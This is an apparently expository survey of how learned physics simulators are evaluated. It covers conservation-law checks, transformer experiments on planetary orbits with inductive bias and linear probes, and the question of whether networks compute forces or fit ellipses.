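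A constraint violation measures how far a prediction goes beyond a hard limit. For a density q, which cannot be negative, Shikhman divides the size of the negative part by the size of the whole:

constraint violation = ‖max(−q, 0)‖ / ‖q‖

For two solid balls of radius R whose centres are a distance s apart, one can measure the overlap as max(0, 2R − s)/(2R).

Failing one of these checks by a wide margin is strong evidence that a rollout is wrong, while passing them is much weaker evidence that it is right. *On the Reliability of N-body Simulations* (2014) gives an example of such a failure from conventional simulations of three bodies in close encounters. The average error in the size of the final orbits was biased, but the bias vanished when the researchers removed the few runs whose energy was off by more than 10 percent.

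### Breaking a law and disagreeing with the true solution

Shikhman computes a separate quantity for energy that is physically allowed but wrong:

reference disagreement = |E(predicted) − E(true)| / |E(true)|

A pendulum simulator with twice the correct friction loses energy too quickly. A check for forbidden energy gain misses this error because the simulated pendulum never gains energy. Detecting it requires comparing the simulation with the true solution.

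To test the package, Shikhman took a problem with a known exact solution, a substance that a current carries along while it spreads out. The total amount of substance is constant, and the "energy", half the average squared concentration, can only fall. He then built four deliberately wrong simulators. The scores below are for a time of 0.2, and zero is perfect:

| Deliberate defect | Error in the state | Forbidden energy gain? | Error in total amount | Disagreement with true energy |
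|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 0.073 | no | 0 | 0.009 |
| Time runs too fast | 0.009 | no | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Spreads four times too quickly | 0.055 | no | 0 | 0.010 |
| Substance appears from nowhere | 0.079 | yes | 0.038 | 0.164 |

Three of the four break neither law. The simulator in which nothing moves conserves the total amount of substance perfectly, yet its state error is nearly the same as that of the simulator that creates substance.

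The package contains other tests that detect some of these cases. One slightly changes the starting state and compares how the predicted and true outcomes respond; the frozen simulator scores 3.8 on it. Another checks whether one long prediction agrees with two shorter ones made in succession, and it detects the simulator whose clock runs fast. This second test is useful only for models that can predict over different lengths of time. A simulator with a fixed time step always passes, however inaccurate it is, because its long prediction is already made up of the shorter ones.

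Training a model to pass a test of this kind does not necessarily improve its forecasts. Shikhman trained some models of a substance carried by a current with a penalty for disagreement between one long prediction and two short ones. The disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.156 percent, but after four full-length predictions in a row, these models had an error of 1.025 percent, compared with 0.890 percent for models trained without the penalty.

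### A low prediction error with a fluctuating energy

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) asked in *Prediction Is Not Physics* whether accurate rollouts also conserve energy. They used a projectile, a pendulum that swings without going over the top, and a mass on a spring. Each trajectory had 200 points spaced 0.005 seconds apart, so it lasted one second, or about half an oscillation for the pendulum and the spring.

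Their simulator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a prediction. It predicted the change in the state over one time step, which was added to the current state to give the next input. The researchers also tried to steer the model towards conserving energy in two ways. They gave it the value of a learned invariant as an extra input. This was a quantity that a separate network had learned to keep constant along each trajectory. After each step, they also adjusted the predicted state to bring its energy closer to the starting value. Another network computed the energy, using a formula it had learned with separate terms for velocity and position.

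They measured how much the true energy fluctuated along each rollout, using its standard deviation:

| System | Mean squared rollout error | Energy fluctuation, true trajectories | Energy fluctuation, rollouts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 6.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 | 23,000 |

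The large ratios are a poor measure of how badly the model performs. Exact trajectories have constant energy, so the fluctuation in the third column is only numerical error in the reference data. Computing the references to more digits would increase the ratios without changing the model.

The absolute values are more informative. With the starting angles and speeds that Bukowski and colleagues used, the pendulum's energy can lie anywhere between −9.8 and 4.5. A fluctuation of 0.023 is less than 0.2 percent of that range and is about what the rollout error would produce. If that error is in the state's own units, a mean squared error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ means a typical error of 0.018. At an angular speed between 1 and 3, a speed error of that size changes the kinetic energy by 0.02 to 0.05. For the pendulum, then, the two measurements seem to reflect much the same error, not a separate failure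 of physics.

The experiment shows that the guidance did not make the rollouts conserve energy. One possible reason is that the learned energy differed slightly from the true energy. The squared correlation between the two was 0.9999. If the starting states were spread evenly over their range, the pendulum's energies have a standard deviation of about 3.3, so that correlation still allows errors of about 0.033. Even if the guidance had held the learned energy exactly constant, the true energy could have fluctuated by more than was observed.

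The results come from one training run per condition and cover only one second of motion. They also do not show whether the energy drifts steadily in one direction or fluctuates around the correct value. The difference matters a lot over long rollouts because a steady drift keeps growing.

A second finding of the same work seems more important for using conservation as a test. Bukowski and colleagues trained a network to output a number that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories, without giving it any information about energy. Training for constancy alone did not recover the energy. The squared correlation between the network's output and the true energy was 0.711 for the projectile, 0.00056 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring.

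One reason is that any function of energy, such as its square, is also constant. The training objective may also have been too lenient, because it compared only neighbouring points, 0.005 seconds apart, and almost any smooth quantity changes very little in that time. When the researchers added a weak term that tied the output to the true energy at the start of each trajectory, the squared correlation rose to at least 0.996 on all three systems, but this requires already knowing the true energy formula.

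A simpler model, a weighted sum of candidate terms, learned only part of the pendulum's energy after a short training run, even with the weak tie to the true energy. It relied mostly on the squared angular speed, which is the kinetic part, and missed the gravitational part. Its squared correlation with the true energy was still 0.78, and it reached 0.9998 with more data and longer training.

### How a wrong rollout can pass

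The simplest way for a prediction to wrongly pass an energy check is to keep the energy constant at the wrong value. If a network predicts the orbit of a planet launched at 1.1 when the planet was actually launched at 1.2, the energy drift measured from the first predicted state is zero. Measured from the true launch, the drift is 41 percent, because the energy is −0.395 instead of −0.28. E(0) should therefore always be calculated from the given starting state. This is harder with video, because someone must first estimate the starting speed from the images.

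A rollout can also follow the right curve at the wrong speed. Suppose a simulator of the spring keeps the amplitude constant but turns the state 1 percent too far at every step. Its energy stays exactly right, but after 2,000 steps it is almost a third of an oscillation ahead, and after about 3,140 steps it puts the mass on the opposite side of the spring's resting point from where it should be.

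Kemunto and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Hamiltonian network for the pendulum. Between 5 and 100 time units, its largest energy error stayed at about 2 × 10⁻⁴, while the mean squared error of the trajectory grew about 330-fold. The energy determines which closed curve a pendulum follows, so nearly all of that growth must come from errors in timing. The forecast was still good at the end, with a typical error of 0.015, but its decline in accuracy did not show up in the energy check.

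Even a complete set of conserved quantities does not determine when a planet reaches each point on its orbit. Energy, angular momentum and a vector towards the point of the orbit nearest the star together fix the ellipse's size, shape and orientation. Cieśliński and Jurgielewicz constructed a numerical method that preserves all three exactly, but they need a separate equation for the timing. *Preserving multiple first integrals by discrete gradients* (2010) measures position errors for methods that keep the planet on exactly the right ellipse. Symplectic updates keep the energy error small over long runs, but they do not remove timing errors.

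A check can also use the wrong energy. The repelled planet in the last section conserved the energy of its learned force perfectly while its true energy rose by 72 times its starting size. Yalovetzky and colleagues state that nothing in their training ties the learned energy to the physical one. The two can still be very close inside the training range. For the pendulum, Kemunto and colleagues found that they differed by at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, about the level at which the error in the true energy had settled. A learned energy can also absorb errors from the time steps used in training, and *Symplectic Neural Networks for learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) reports that correcting for these errors afterwards brings the learned energy closer to the true one.

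Finally, forcing the conserved quantity to stay constant can make a simulator pass a conservation check. Wang, Wei and Ling (2026) tried this in *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts*, with a model of electrons and ions in a plasma. The network's mean squared error was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ on single steps but 42 over rollouts of up to 128 steps, in which the densities should have stayed near 1. The total charge, which should be constant, also drifted. They then corrected the total after every step by adding the same amount of one kind of particle everywhere. The error in the total charge fell from 4.5 to about 10⁻¹², but the rollout error rose from 42 to 67. The correction had put charge in the wrong places, which changed the electric field and made the particles move wrongly.

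Conventional simulations have the same problem. *PeTar* (2020), which describes a program for simulating star clusters, warns that energy conservation "can be misleading" when simulations make different approximations. If a simulation treats every pair of stars orbiting each other as isolated from the rest of the cluster, it conserves energy much better because the hardest encounters to compute no longer occur, but its prediction of how the cluster evolves is completely wrong.

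## The transformer that predicted planets' positions but not the force on them

Conservation checks test only the motion a simulator predicts, and a rollout can pass them even if the model has not learned the law of motion. Another approach is to teach the model a new task that would be easy if it had learned that law. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' positions, then retrained copies of it to predict quantities that follow from a planet's state, such as the force of gravity. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples for this. The original model predicted positions almost perfectly, but the retrained copies got the forces badly wrong.

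### Ten million artificial solar systems

The training data were 10 million sequences, each from a different artificial solar system with one star and between one and ten planets. The orbits' semi-major axes ranged from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU). The stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass, and the planets ranged from a little below Mercury's mass to about Jupiter's. Vafa and colleagues computed the positions from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a fixed ellipse at any time. The planets did not attract one another and the star did not move, so every training orbit was an exact ellipse.

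Each sequence begins with a marker for the time between observations, either a week or six months. It then lists the position of each planet in turn, one time step after another, for a total of 1,000 positions. The transformer works with a fixed vocabulary of symbols, called tokens, so Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU (2 million kilometres) wide. Each position takes one token for x and one for y, and the whole training set contains 20 billion tokens. They also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well.

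The transformer has 109 million adjustable weights. On held-out solar systems its R², the share of the variation in position that its predictions explain, was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets far from their star barely move between observations. Predicting that each planet stays where it last was already explains about 99.8 percent of the variation around each orbit's average position. Comparing the transformer's error with the error of this simple rule is more informative. The transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and roughly 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

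### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues developed a test called an inductive bias probe to find out what the transformer had learned besides forecasting. The probe measures what kind of function a trained model tends to learn from only a few examples of a new task.

The experimenter first specifies a world model, which here means a set of possible states and a rule that assigns a state to every input. The experimenter then builds many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, and fine-tunes (continues training) a separate copy of the trained model on each one. Each dataset labels only a few inputs, so the copy must extrapolate to the rest, and how it extrapolates shows which inputs it treats as alike.

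The simplest of Vafa and colleagues' examples is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and a sequence records its moves, R for right and L for left. (A third symbol, for standing still, makes no difference here.) The sequences R and RLR both end at position 2, so they share a state, while RR ends at position 3. Suppose each dataset assigns 0 or 1 to every position by tossing a coin. Three imaginary models would then extrapolate as follows:

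| What the model's output depends on | R and RLR get the same output | R and RR get the same output |
|---|---|---|
| The walker's position | always | half the time |
| Nothing (one output for every sequence) | always | always |
| The number of moves | half the time | half the time |

Only the first model uses the state. The second respects state, since it never separates two sequences that end in the same place, but it does not distinguish between different states. The third gives different outputs to different states as often as it should, but it also separates sequences that share a state. Detecting both faults takes two scores:

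respecting state: R-IB = P( m(x_i; D) = m(x_j; D) | same state )

distinguishing state: D-IB = 1 − P( m(x_i; D) = m(x_j; D) | different states )

Here m(x; D) is the output for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and P is the probability over datasets and pairs of inputs. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

A planet's state varies continuously, so two inputs almost never share one exactly. The general version of the probe therefore asks how well the output for one input predicts the output for another. This is the extrapolative predictability:

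I(x_i, x_j) = −min_h E_D[ ℓ( h(m(x_i; D)), m(x_j; D) ) ]

E_D is the average over datasets, ℓ is a measure of error, and h is the best function, from a chosen set of simple ones, for turning the first output into a prediction of the second. For the planets, Vafa and colleagues allowed only the function that leaves the output unchanged and used the squared error, which reduces the formula to

I(x_i, x_j) = −E_D[ (m(x_i; D) − m(x_j; D))² ]

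The highest possible value is zero, when the two outputs agree after every fine-tuning.

Next they compute the same quantity, I*, for an oracle, a simple method that receives the true state and fits each dataset from that. The bias toward the world model is the model's average predictability over all pairs for which the oracle's lies between two limits, s and s′:

IB(s, s′) = E[ I(x_i, x_j) | s ≤ I*(x_i, x_j) ≤ s′ ]

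If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, a plot of one against the other follows the diagonal.

### What the probe found

The state of a planet and its star consists of six numbers: two masses, two components of relative position and two of relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues built 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which every output was a weighted sum of these six numbers. They chose the weights from random draws so that distances between outputs resembled distances between states. They then fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each dataset and compared the copies' outputs on 2,000 held-out inputs. The copies often gave similar outputs for states that were very different, and often gave different outputs for states that were very similar.

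This failure may have little to do with gravity. Positions in the data run to tens of AU, while a star's mass is at most 5 and a planet's at most 0.001. Unless Vafa and colleagues rescaled the six numbers, the weighted sum depends mostly on position, and the input already includes the planet's latest position. If so, the copies failed to generalize a nearly linear function of two coordinates from 100 examples, a more basic task than learning Newtonian mechanics. That would fit the later explanation by Liu and colleagues, who blame dividing coordinates into bins and giving the model a long history of positions.

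Transformers also did poorly on the probe outside physics. For the walker on five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, the lowest of five network designs, although its predicted moves were always legal. On Othello, a board game in which the state is the arrangement of discs, the transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

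Vafa and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and distinguishing them does little to help a network trained only to predict the next move. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves.

### Forces without a law

The force tests are easier to interpret, because each has one correct answer. In the first, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our own solar system, with the true force vector for 1 percent of the observations, at most ten per planet. They divided the forces in each sequence by the largest one. The correct output is then

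F = −(r_min² / |r|²) · r/|r|

where r is the vector from the Sun to the planet and r_min the planet's smallest distance in the sequence. Both masses have dropped out. For the Earth, whose distance from the Sun hardly changes, the answer is an arrow of nearly constant length that points at the Sun. The fine-tuned transformer's arrows were poor all the same. The oracle, which averaged the labelled forces at the two most similar true states, did well, so the labels were sufficient for a method that used the state.

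Christou and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a transformer of similar size and the same 7,000 bins, trained on 100,000 single-planet orbits. They supplied 25 true forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was 0.337, which would put the predicted forces about 70 degrees off if the error were the same everywhere. The average rose to 0.544 when the network predicted changes in position relative to the star and also trained on how its internal activations change over time. The weakness therefore depends partly on how the orbit is represented and how the network is trained, though both averages come from a single pretraining run.

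The second test concerned the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 10,000 solar systems with one planet each. The training set contained the forces along the orbit for 9,000 systems and the force at two moments for the other 1,000, which were the test systems. They then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that reproduces given numbers, to the model's predictions for the test systems. The search could combine the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. These operations are more than enough to express Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

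They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula found for the force | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | apart from the erratic sine term, grows with distance and shrinks with the star's mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) | practically constant, because m₁ is at most 0.001 |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | swings rapidly with the planet's mass and depends on nothing else |
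| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | swings between positive and negative |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | depends only on the star's mass |

When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for all five samples.

The five formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions follow no short law in m₁, m₂ and r. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas are poor evidence that the model contains five laws, because all five samples come from one fine-tuned model and one pool of test points, so the model computes the same function in every case. Only the formula found by the search differs, and a search applied to numbers with no simple pattern tends to fit accidental features of each sample. Two of the formulas look like the result of this, since the second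 is in effect a constant and the third assigns each planet something close to a random number.

A graph network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design had earlier recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, so finding that law is not too hard for a neural network.

### Could the model have known the planet's mass?

In Newton's law, the strength of the force depends on the planet's mass, but the transformer receives only positions and the time between them. Whether the masses can be inferred from the positions depends on how Vafa and colleagues generated the data.

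The star's mass is recoverable. In units of years, AU and solar masses, Kepler's third law gives it as

m₂ = a³/T²

with a the semi-major axis and T the period. A planet with a semi-major axis of 4 AU and a period of 8 years has a star of one solar mass. If its period is 4 years, the star has four solar masses.

A planet's mass can't be inferred from its path in these data, because the mass drops out of the equation of motion and the planet neither moves its star nor disturbs its neighbours. The lightest and heaviest planets in the training set would follow the same path if they started with the same position and velocity, even though the forces on them differ by a factor of 10,000. Even a model that computed every acceleration perfectly could not infer the strength of the force from that path.

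The two labelled moments from each test system are meant to deal with this. Within one system only the distance changes, so a single true force is enough to determine the product of the masses. But the transformer does not receive that force as an input when it makes its predictions. It must store the right constant for each of 1,000 systems in its weights during fine-tuning and later recognise each system from its positions, which tests memory as much as mechanics. The oracle receives both masses directly, so its success shows that the state and the labels together are sufficient, but not how well any method could do from positions.

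The December 2025 revision of the paper includes a variant that mostly avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, with positions measured from the centre of mass. Both bodies now move, and the ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses. Kepler's third law gives the sum. The masses can still be hard to infer, however. If two equal bodies with a combined mass of 0.01 solar masses are 20 AU apart and observed weekly, a sequence of 1,000 positions covers less than ten years for each body, and gravity bends each path away from a straight line by only about one and a half bins. With six-month intervals, the sequence covers 250 years and the curvature is obvious.

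Results on the probe were nearly the same as before. They stayed poor even when Vafa and colleagues made the task easier by labelling two moments in every sequence and testing on the rest. The search for a force law returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which they call nonsensical. The formula is wrong because it omits one mass and falls about 8,000-fold between 1 and 10 AU, where the true force falls 100-fold. But unlike any of the five earlier formulas, it both increases with a mass and decreases with distance. Missing information may therefore have caused part of the earlier failure, though one formula is weak evidence.

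The missing mass values cannot explain the errors in the force-vector test, because the masses cancel there. They also cannot explain the errors in Christou and colleagues' replication, because the direction of the force does not depend on mass. The wrong force vectors are therefore stronger evidence than the strange formulas.

### Whether fine-tuning hides what the model had learned

Fine-tuning changes the network being tested. The force-vector experiment fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps on eight orbits, which could be enough to overwrite something useful it had already learned.

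Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this happened. They repeated the orbital experiment and added a linear probe, which tries to reproduce a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations and leaves the network itself unchanged. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits drawn from outside the pretraining distribution, apparently beyond its ranges:

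| Method of obtaining the force | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit to the raw input | 0.45 | 65 |
| Linear probe of the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 82 |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were also harder to read from the activations that changed most, but mass was not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of exactly 1.

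The same finding suggests another explanation for part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 in the table. In their fluid experiments, the researchers fitted all the probes to examples from the pretraining data. If they did the same here, the linear probe learned from many kinds of solar system and the fine-tuned network from only one, so part of the gap would come from the variety of the labels. Fitting the linear probe to only the eight solar-system orbits would separate the two causes.

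A linear probe could read the "force" from a network that does not use force to make its predictions. A planet's angular speed is h/r², where h is its angular momentum per unit mass. Because h is constant along any one orbit, the angular speed there is exactly proportional to the force. A network that only continues ellipses must still work out how far round the planet moves in the next step, and for short steps this calculation yields a quantity proportional to 1/r². Internò and colleagues' symbolic regression is consistent with this. From the linear probe's output it recovered a 1/r² term plus a leftover function of distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

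Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. On simulated supernova explosions, the pretrained networks forecast badly and the linear probe found almost nothing. Full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71 with the gas's internal energy, evidently because the network learned the quantity during the test.

Some evidence from the inductive bias probe suggests that fine-tuning does not gradually damage the model. Vafa and colleagues varied the length of fine-tuning on Othello, and the transformer's two scores were almost the same after 50 steps (0.71 and 0.62) as after 500 (0.71 and 0.63). They did not report the same check for the force experiments, which ran much longer.

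Vafa and colleagues could also reply that they set out to measure adaptation. People value a pretrained model largely because they can adapt it to new problems with little data, and information in its activations is of little help if it disappears during fine-tuning. The two studies are compatible. Internò and colleagues give fair evidence that the pretrained network contains something closely related to the force, and Vafa and colleagues give fair evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on a few orbits does not use it. Neither study establishes whether the network's forecasts of position depend on a force. Testing that would require altering the relevant activations and checking whether the predicted orbit changes as Newton's law requires.

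### Language models on the same task in 2025

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three general-purpose language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions and the true strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the others. They told the models that a planet was orbiting the Sun, which was at the origin, but not that the values they were predicting were forces.

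The prompt contained enough information to work out the rule without the missing masses. In the paper's sample prompt, multiplying two of the given values by the squared distance from the Sun gives 0.02118 and 0.02119. Dividing that constant by the squared distance gives every missing value. Still, most of the models' answers were poor. Symbolic regression on these answers returned F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

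These formulas are weak evidence of how the models reasoned. The five solar systems provide only five values of each mass. The force varied by about a tenth within the first system but was about fifteen times stronger there than in the second. A model that predicted one typical force per system would capture most of the variation, and a formula containing a single mass could then fit its answers without including distance. The result also does not describe current systems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, using web search and running code, correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics.

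### A new task rather than a new kind of orbit

The experiments by Vafa and colleagues support a narrower claim than their summary for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, which says that their transformer acquired "a warped understanding of the world with no resemblance to Newtonian mechanics". The held-out orbits that the transformer forecast well came from the same distribution as its training orbits. They also chose that distribution to include our solar system, where they tested the force vectors. For the force-magnitude test, they selected the moments whose states were closest to those in the fine-tuning data.

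Only the task changed, from predicting positions to predicting force, and the transformer failed to carry over what it had learned. The study did not test whether the transformer's position forecasts would fail for a planet that starts faster than any in training. A Keplerian model, which only continues ellipses, would do well on every forecast in the paper.

The clearest test of that possibility could run only briefly on this transformer, because its vocabulary has no tokens for positions beyond 50 AU. A planet launched from 1 AU at exactly the Sun's escape speed passes that distance after about 27 years, or 55 of the six-month steps.

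## Ellipse fitting, force computation and forecasts for changed orbits

A transformer that forecasts planetary motion accurately could be extending ellipses fitted to past positions or computing forces. Liu and colleagues investigated which it does, and why the planetary transformer of Vafa and colleagues got forces wrong. They varied how the network receives positions, how it trains and how many past positions it can use. In their experiments, the number of past positions determined which method the network used.

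### Coordinates cut into bins

The original transformer receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins along an axis, rather than as a number. Each bin has its own embedding, a list of 768 adjustable numbers that starts out random. Before training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network has to learn from its data which bins lie close together.

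Liu and colleagues checked how well it had learned this, using the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released. A linear probe of the embeddings recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. The bins run from −50 to 50 AU, so the unexplained 14 percent of the variation still corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The embeddings of points on a circular orbit fell into four clouds, one for each quarter of the circle, with little order inside each cloud.

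Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call this a "deal breaker". They argue that a network that cannot work out the distance to the star cannot compute a force that depends on it. But the same network forecast positions with errors far smaller than 11 AU, so it must somewhere recover which positions are close together, perhaps in its later layers or in a form that a linear probe misses (a possibility they allow for). Still, a poor spatial representation at the input probably makes any function of distance harder to learn from a few examples.

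They trained small transformers on sine waves cut into bins to find out what improves the map. The unexplained share of the variation, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Making embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data had slowed markedly by 100 million training positions, while cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map greatly. But for planets, 128 bins across 100 AU would each be 0.78 AU wide, twice Mercury's distance from the Sun.

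### Continuous positions and noisy training

Supplying coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the problem, since nearby positions are then similar inputs. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. This is probably because errors grow during rollouts. In Liu and colleagues' simplest network, these errors sent planets into the star or off to infinity.

To fix this, they added random noise to all the past positions during training but kept the target position exact. The network was then trained on slightly wrong histories, like those it gets in a rollout. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate gave the best rollouts. With less noise, errors still built up, and with more, the noise obscured the motion.

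Liu and colleagues then compared binned and continuous coordinates, using the best number of bins for the former and the best noise level for the latter. Continuous coordinates gave a lower average distance error at every amount of training data. Without noise, they could do worse than the best binned networks when data were plentiful, which is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' experience.

Noise of 0.1 is large for these orbits. A planet on a circle of radius 1 has a speed of 1 and moves only 0.2 between recorded positions, so a velocity calculated from two consecutive positions with that much noise is off by about 0.7 in each component. A network trained on such data does better when it combines more past positions. The noise that stabilises rollouts therefore also favours fitting a curve to a long history.

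### Why two positions are enough to compute the motion

Newton's equation gives the planet's acceleration, the second derivative of its position, so a position and a velocity determine everything that follows. Two successive positions can stand in for them. For a short time step Δt,

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where r is now the position and a the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last bends it towards the star. Gravity depends only on where the planet is, so a(t) requires only the latest position.

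For example, a body on a circular orbit of radius 1, with Δt = 0.2, might have (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0) as its last two positions. The straight-line terms put the next position at (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration at (1, 0) is (−1, 0), which adds (−0.04, 0) and gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987), so a single force computation removes almost all of the straight-line error.

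The formula breaks down when a planet passes close to its star. Liu and colleagues' most elongated small orbits, with a semi-major axis of 0.5 and an eccentricity of 0.8, come within 0.1 of the star, where the acceleration is 100. The formula's last term then moves the planet 4 units, although the whole ellipse is only 1 unit long. Two positions and the law still determine such an orbit if the planet's direction of travel around the star is known, but a network must compute something more elaborate than one force and one step to get these passes right.

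### How to continue an ellipse

A Keplerian model can use the whole history. Every orbit around the star satisfies

|r| = p − A_x·x − A_y·y

where p sets the orbit's size and A is a vector that points from the star to the orbit's nearest point and has the eccentricity as its length. (Up to a constant factor, it is the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector.) Each past position gives one equation in the same three unknowns, p, A_x and A_y. Three exact positions are enough to solve for them, and with noisy positions every additional one improves the fit. To place the planet on the curve at the next time step, the model can use Kepler's second law, by which the line from star to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. No step of this calculation needs a force.

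To see which method their networks resembled, Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the internal activations, looking for the force and for the ellipse's two axes and its Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. They kept the best score from any layer:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

At lengths in between, the scores moved steadily from one pattern to the other.

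The ellipse-like network nevertheless forecast better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater robustness to noise, and the design of their test helps explain the advantage. Each network receives 50 true positions and generates 50 more. The ellipse-like network has room for 100 positions, so all 50 true ones remain in its input until the end, whereas a network with room for two has only its own predictions as input from the third step onwards.

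Even a network that computed every force perfectly would amplify small errors in position. On the circular orbit, an error of 0.001 in one of the two positions, along the direction of travel, changes the inferred speed by 0.005. If that speed is too high, the predicted planet enters a slightly larger orbit with a longer period, and after 50 steps it is about 0.15 units behind, 150 times the original error. A more accurate forecast within the training distribution therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the law better.

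### What the probes leave open

In the summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues write that a suitably trained model "begins to infer the underlying gravitational forces". The probes show that the force can be read from the network, but the network may not use it. In these data the force depends only on the latest position, so a network could produce something close to it as an intermediate step in a different calculation.

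The R² scores also need careful interpretation because a few close passes contribute most of the variation in force. On the training orbits, force ranges from about 0.08 at the farthest point to 100 at the nearest. A network could represent the force accurately over most of every orbit and still score only 0.9.

In a small follow-up, *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, Yang (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 past positions and subtracted the ellipse score from the force score. The result was −0.273, a stronger lean towards ellipses than in Liu and colleagues' scores. Adding the output of a separately trained graph network to the transformer's input raised the difference to −0.115, which Yang interprets as a shift towards a Newtonian model. But a graph network that relates star and planet may already encode force-like quantities, which a probe can detect whether or not the transformer uses them.

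Liu and colleagues also speculate that a force-based model would correctly predict orbits unlike any in its training data, while a curve fitter would not. Their forecasts all concern orbits from the training ranges, and the claim may not hold in general. The training orbits extend from 0.1 to 3.6 units from the star, and a network can match the force there and still get it badly wrong at 10. An ellipse fitter might do better than expected, because the equation for |r| also describes a hyperbola once A is longer than 1. With a heavier star, the ellipse fitter could have the advantage, because the star's mass can be inferred from the long history it uses but not from the two positions the force-based model uses.

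The speculation is more plausible for systems whose motion doesn't follow simple curves. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu notes that a geometric approach fails for chaotic motion, where Newton's law still applies, and suggests that training on more varied tasks would favour computing forces. Liu also advises against strictly limiting past inputs, since a video generator, for example, needs a long memory to stay consistent.

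### Training a transformer to report angular momentum

Christou and colleagues did test forecasts for changed orbits, though with a different kind of network. Their transformer keeps the 7,000 bins and can use about 500 past frames, so if Liu and colleagues are right, it should at best fit ellipses. In a standard test, it receives 32 frames from each of 16 held-out systems and generates 128 more.

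The two bodies in each system have masses between 0.0001 and 0.0101 solar masses, and the heavier one serves as the star. The heaviest star is only about ten times as heavy as Jupiter, so planets orbit slowly. A typical orbit, with a semi-major axis of 16 AU and a combined mass of 0.01 solar masses, takes 640 years. The 128 generated frames cover 62 years at the longer of two sampling intervals and 2.4 years at the shorter, so most forecasts cover a small arc of an orbit. Only planets close to their star complete a full orbit in that time.

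In one change to the training, the researchers added a second output to predict the planet's angular momentum. They included its error in the training loss, calculating the correct values from the true velocities and masses. The second output is not used for forecasting, so any improvement must come from its effect on the rest of the network.

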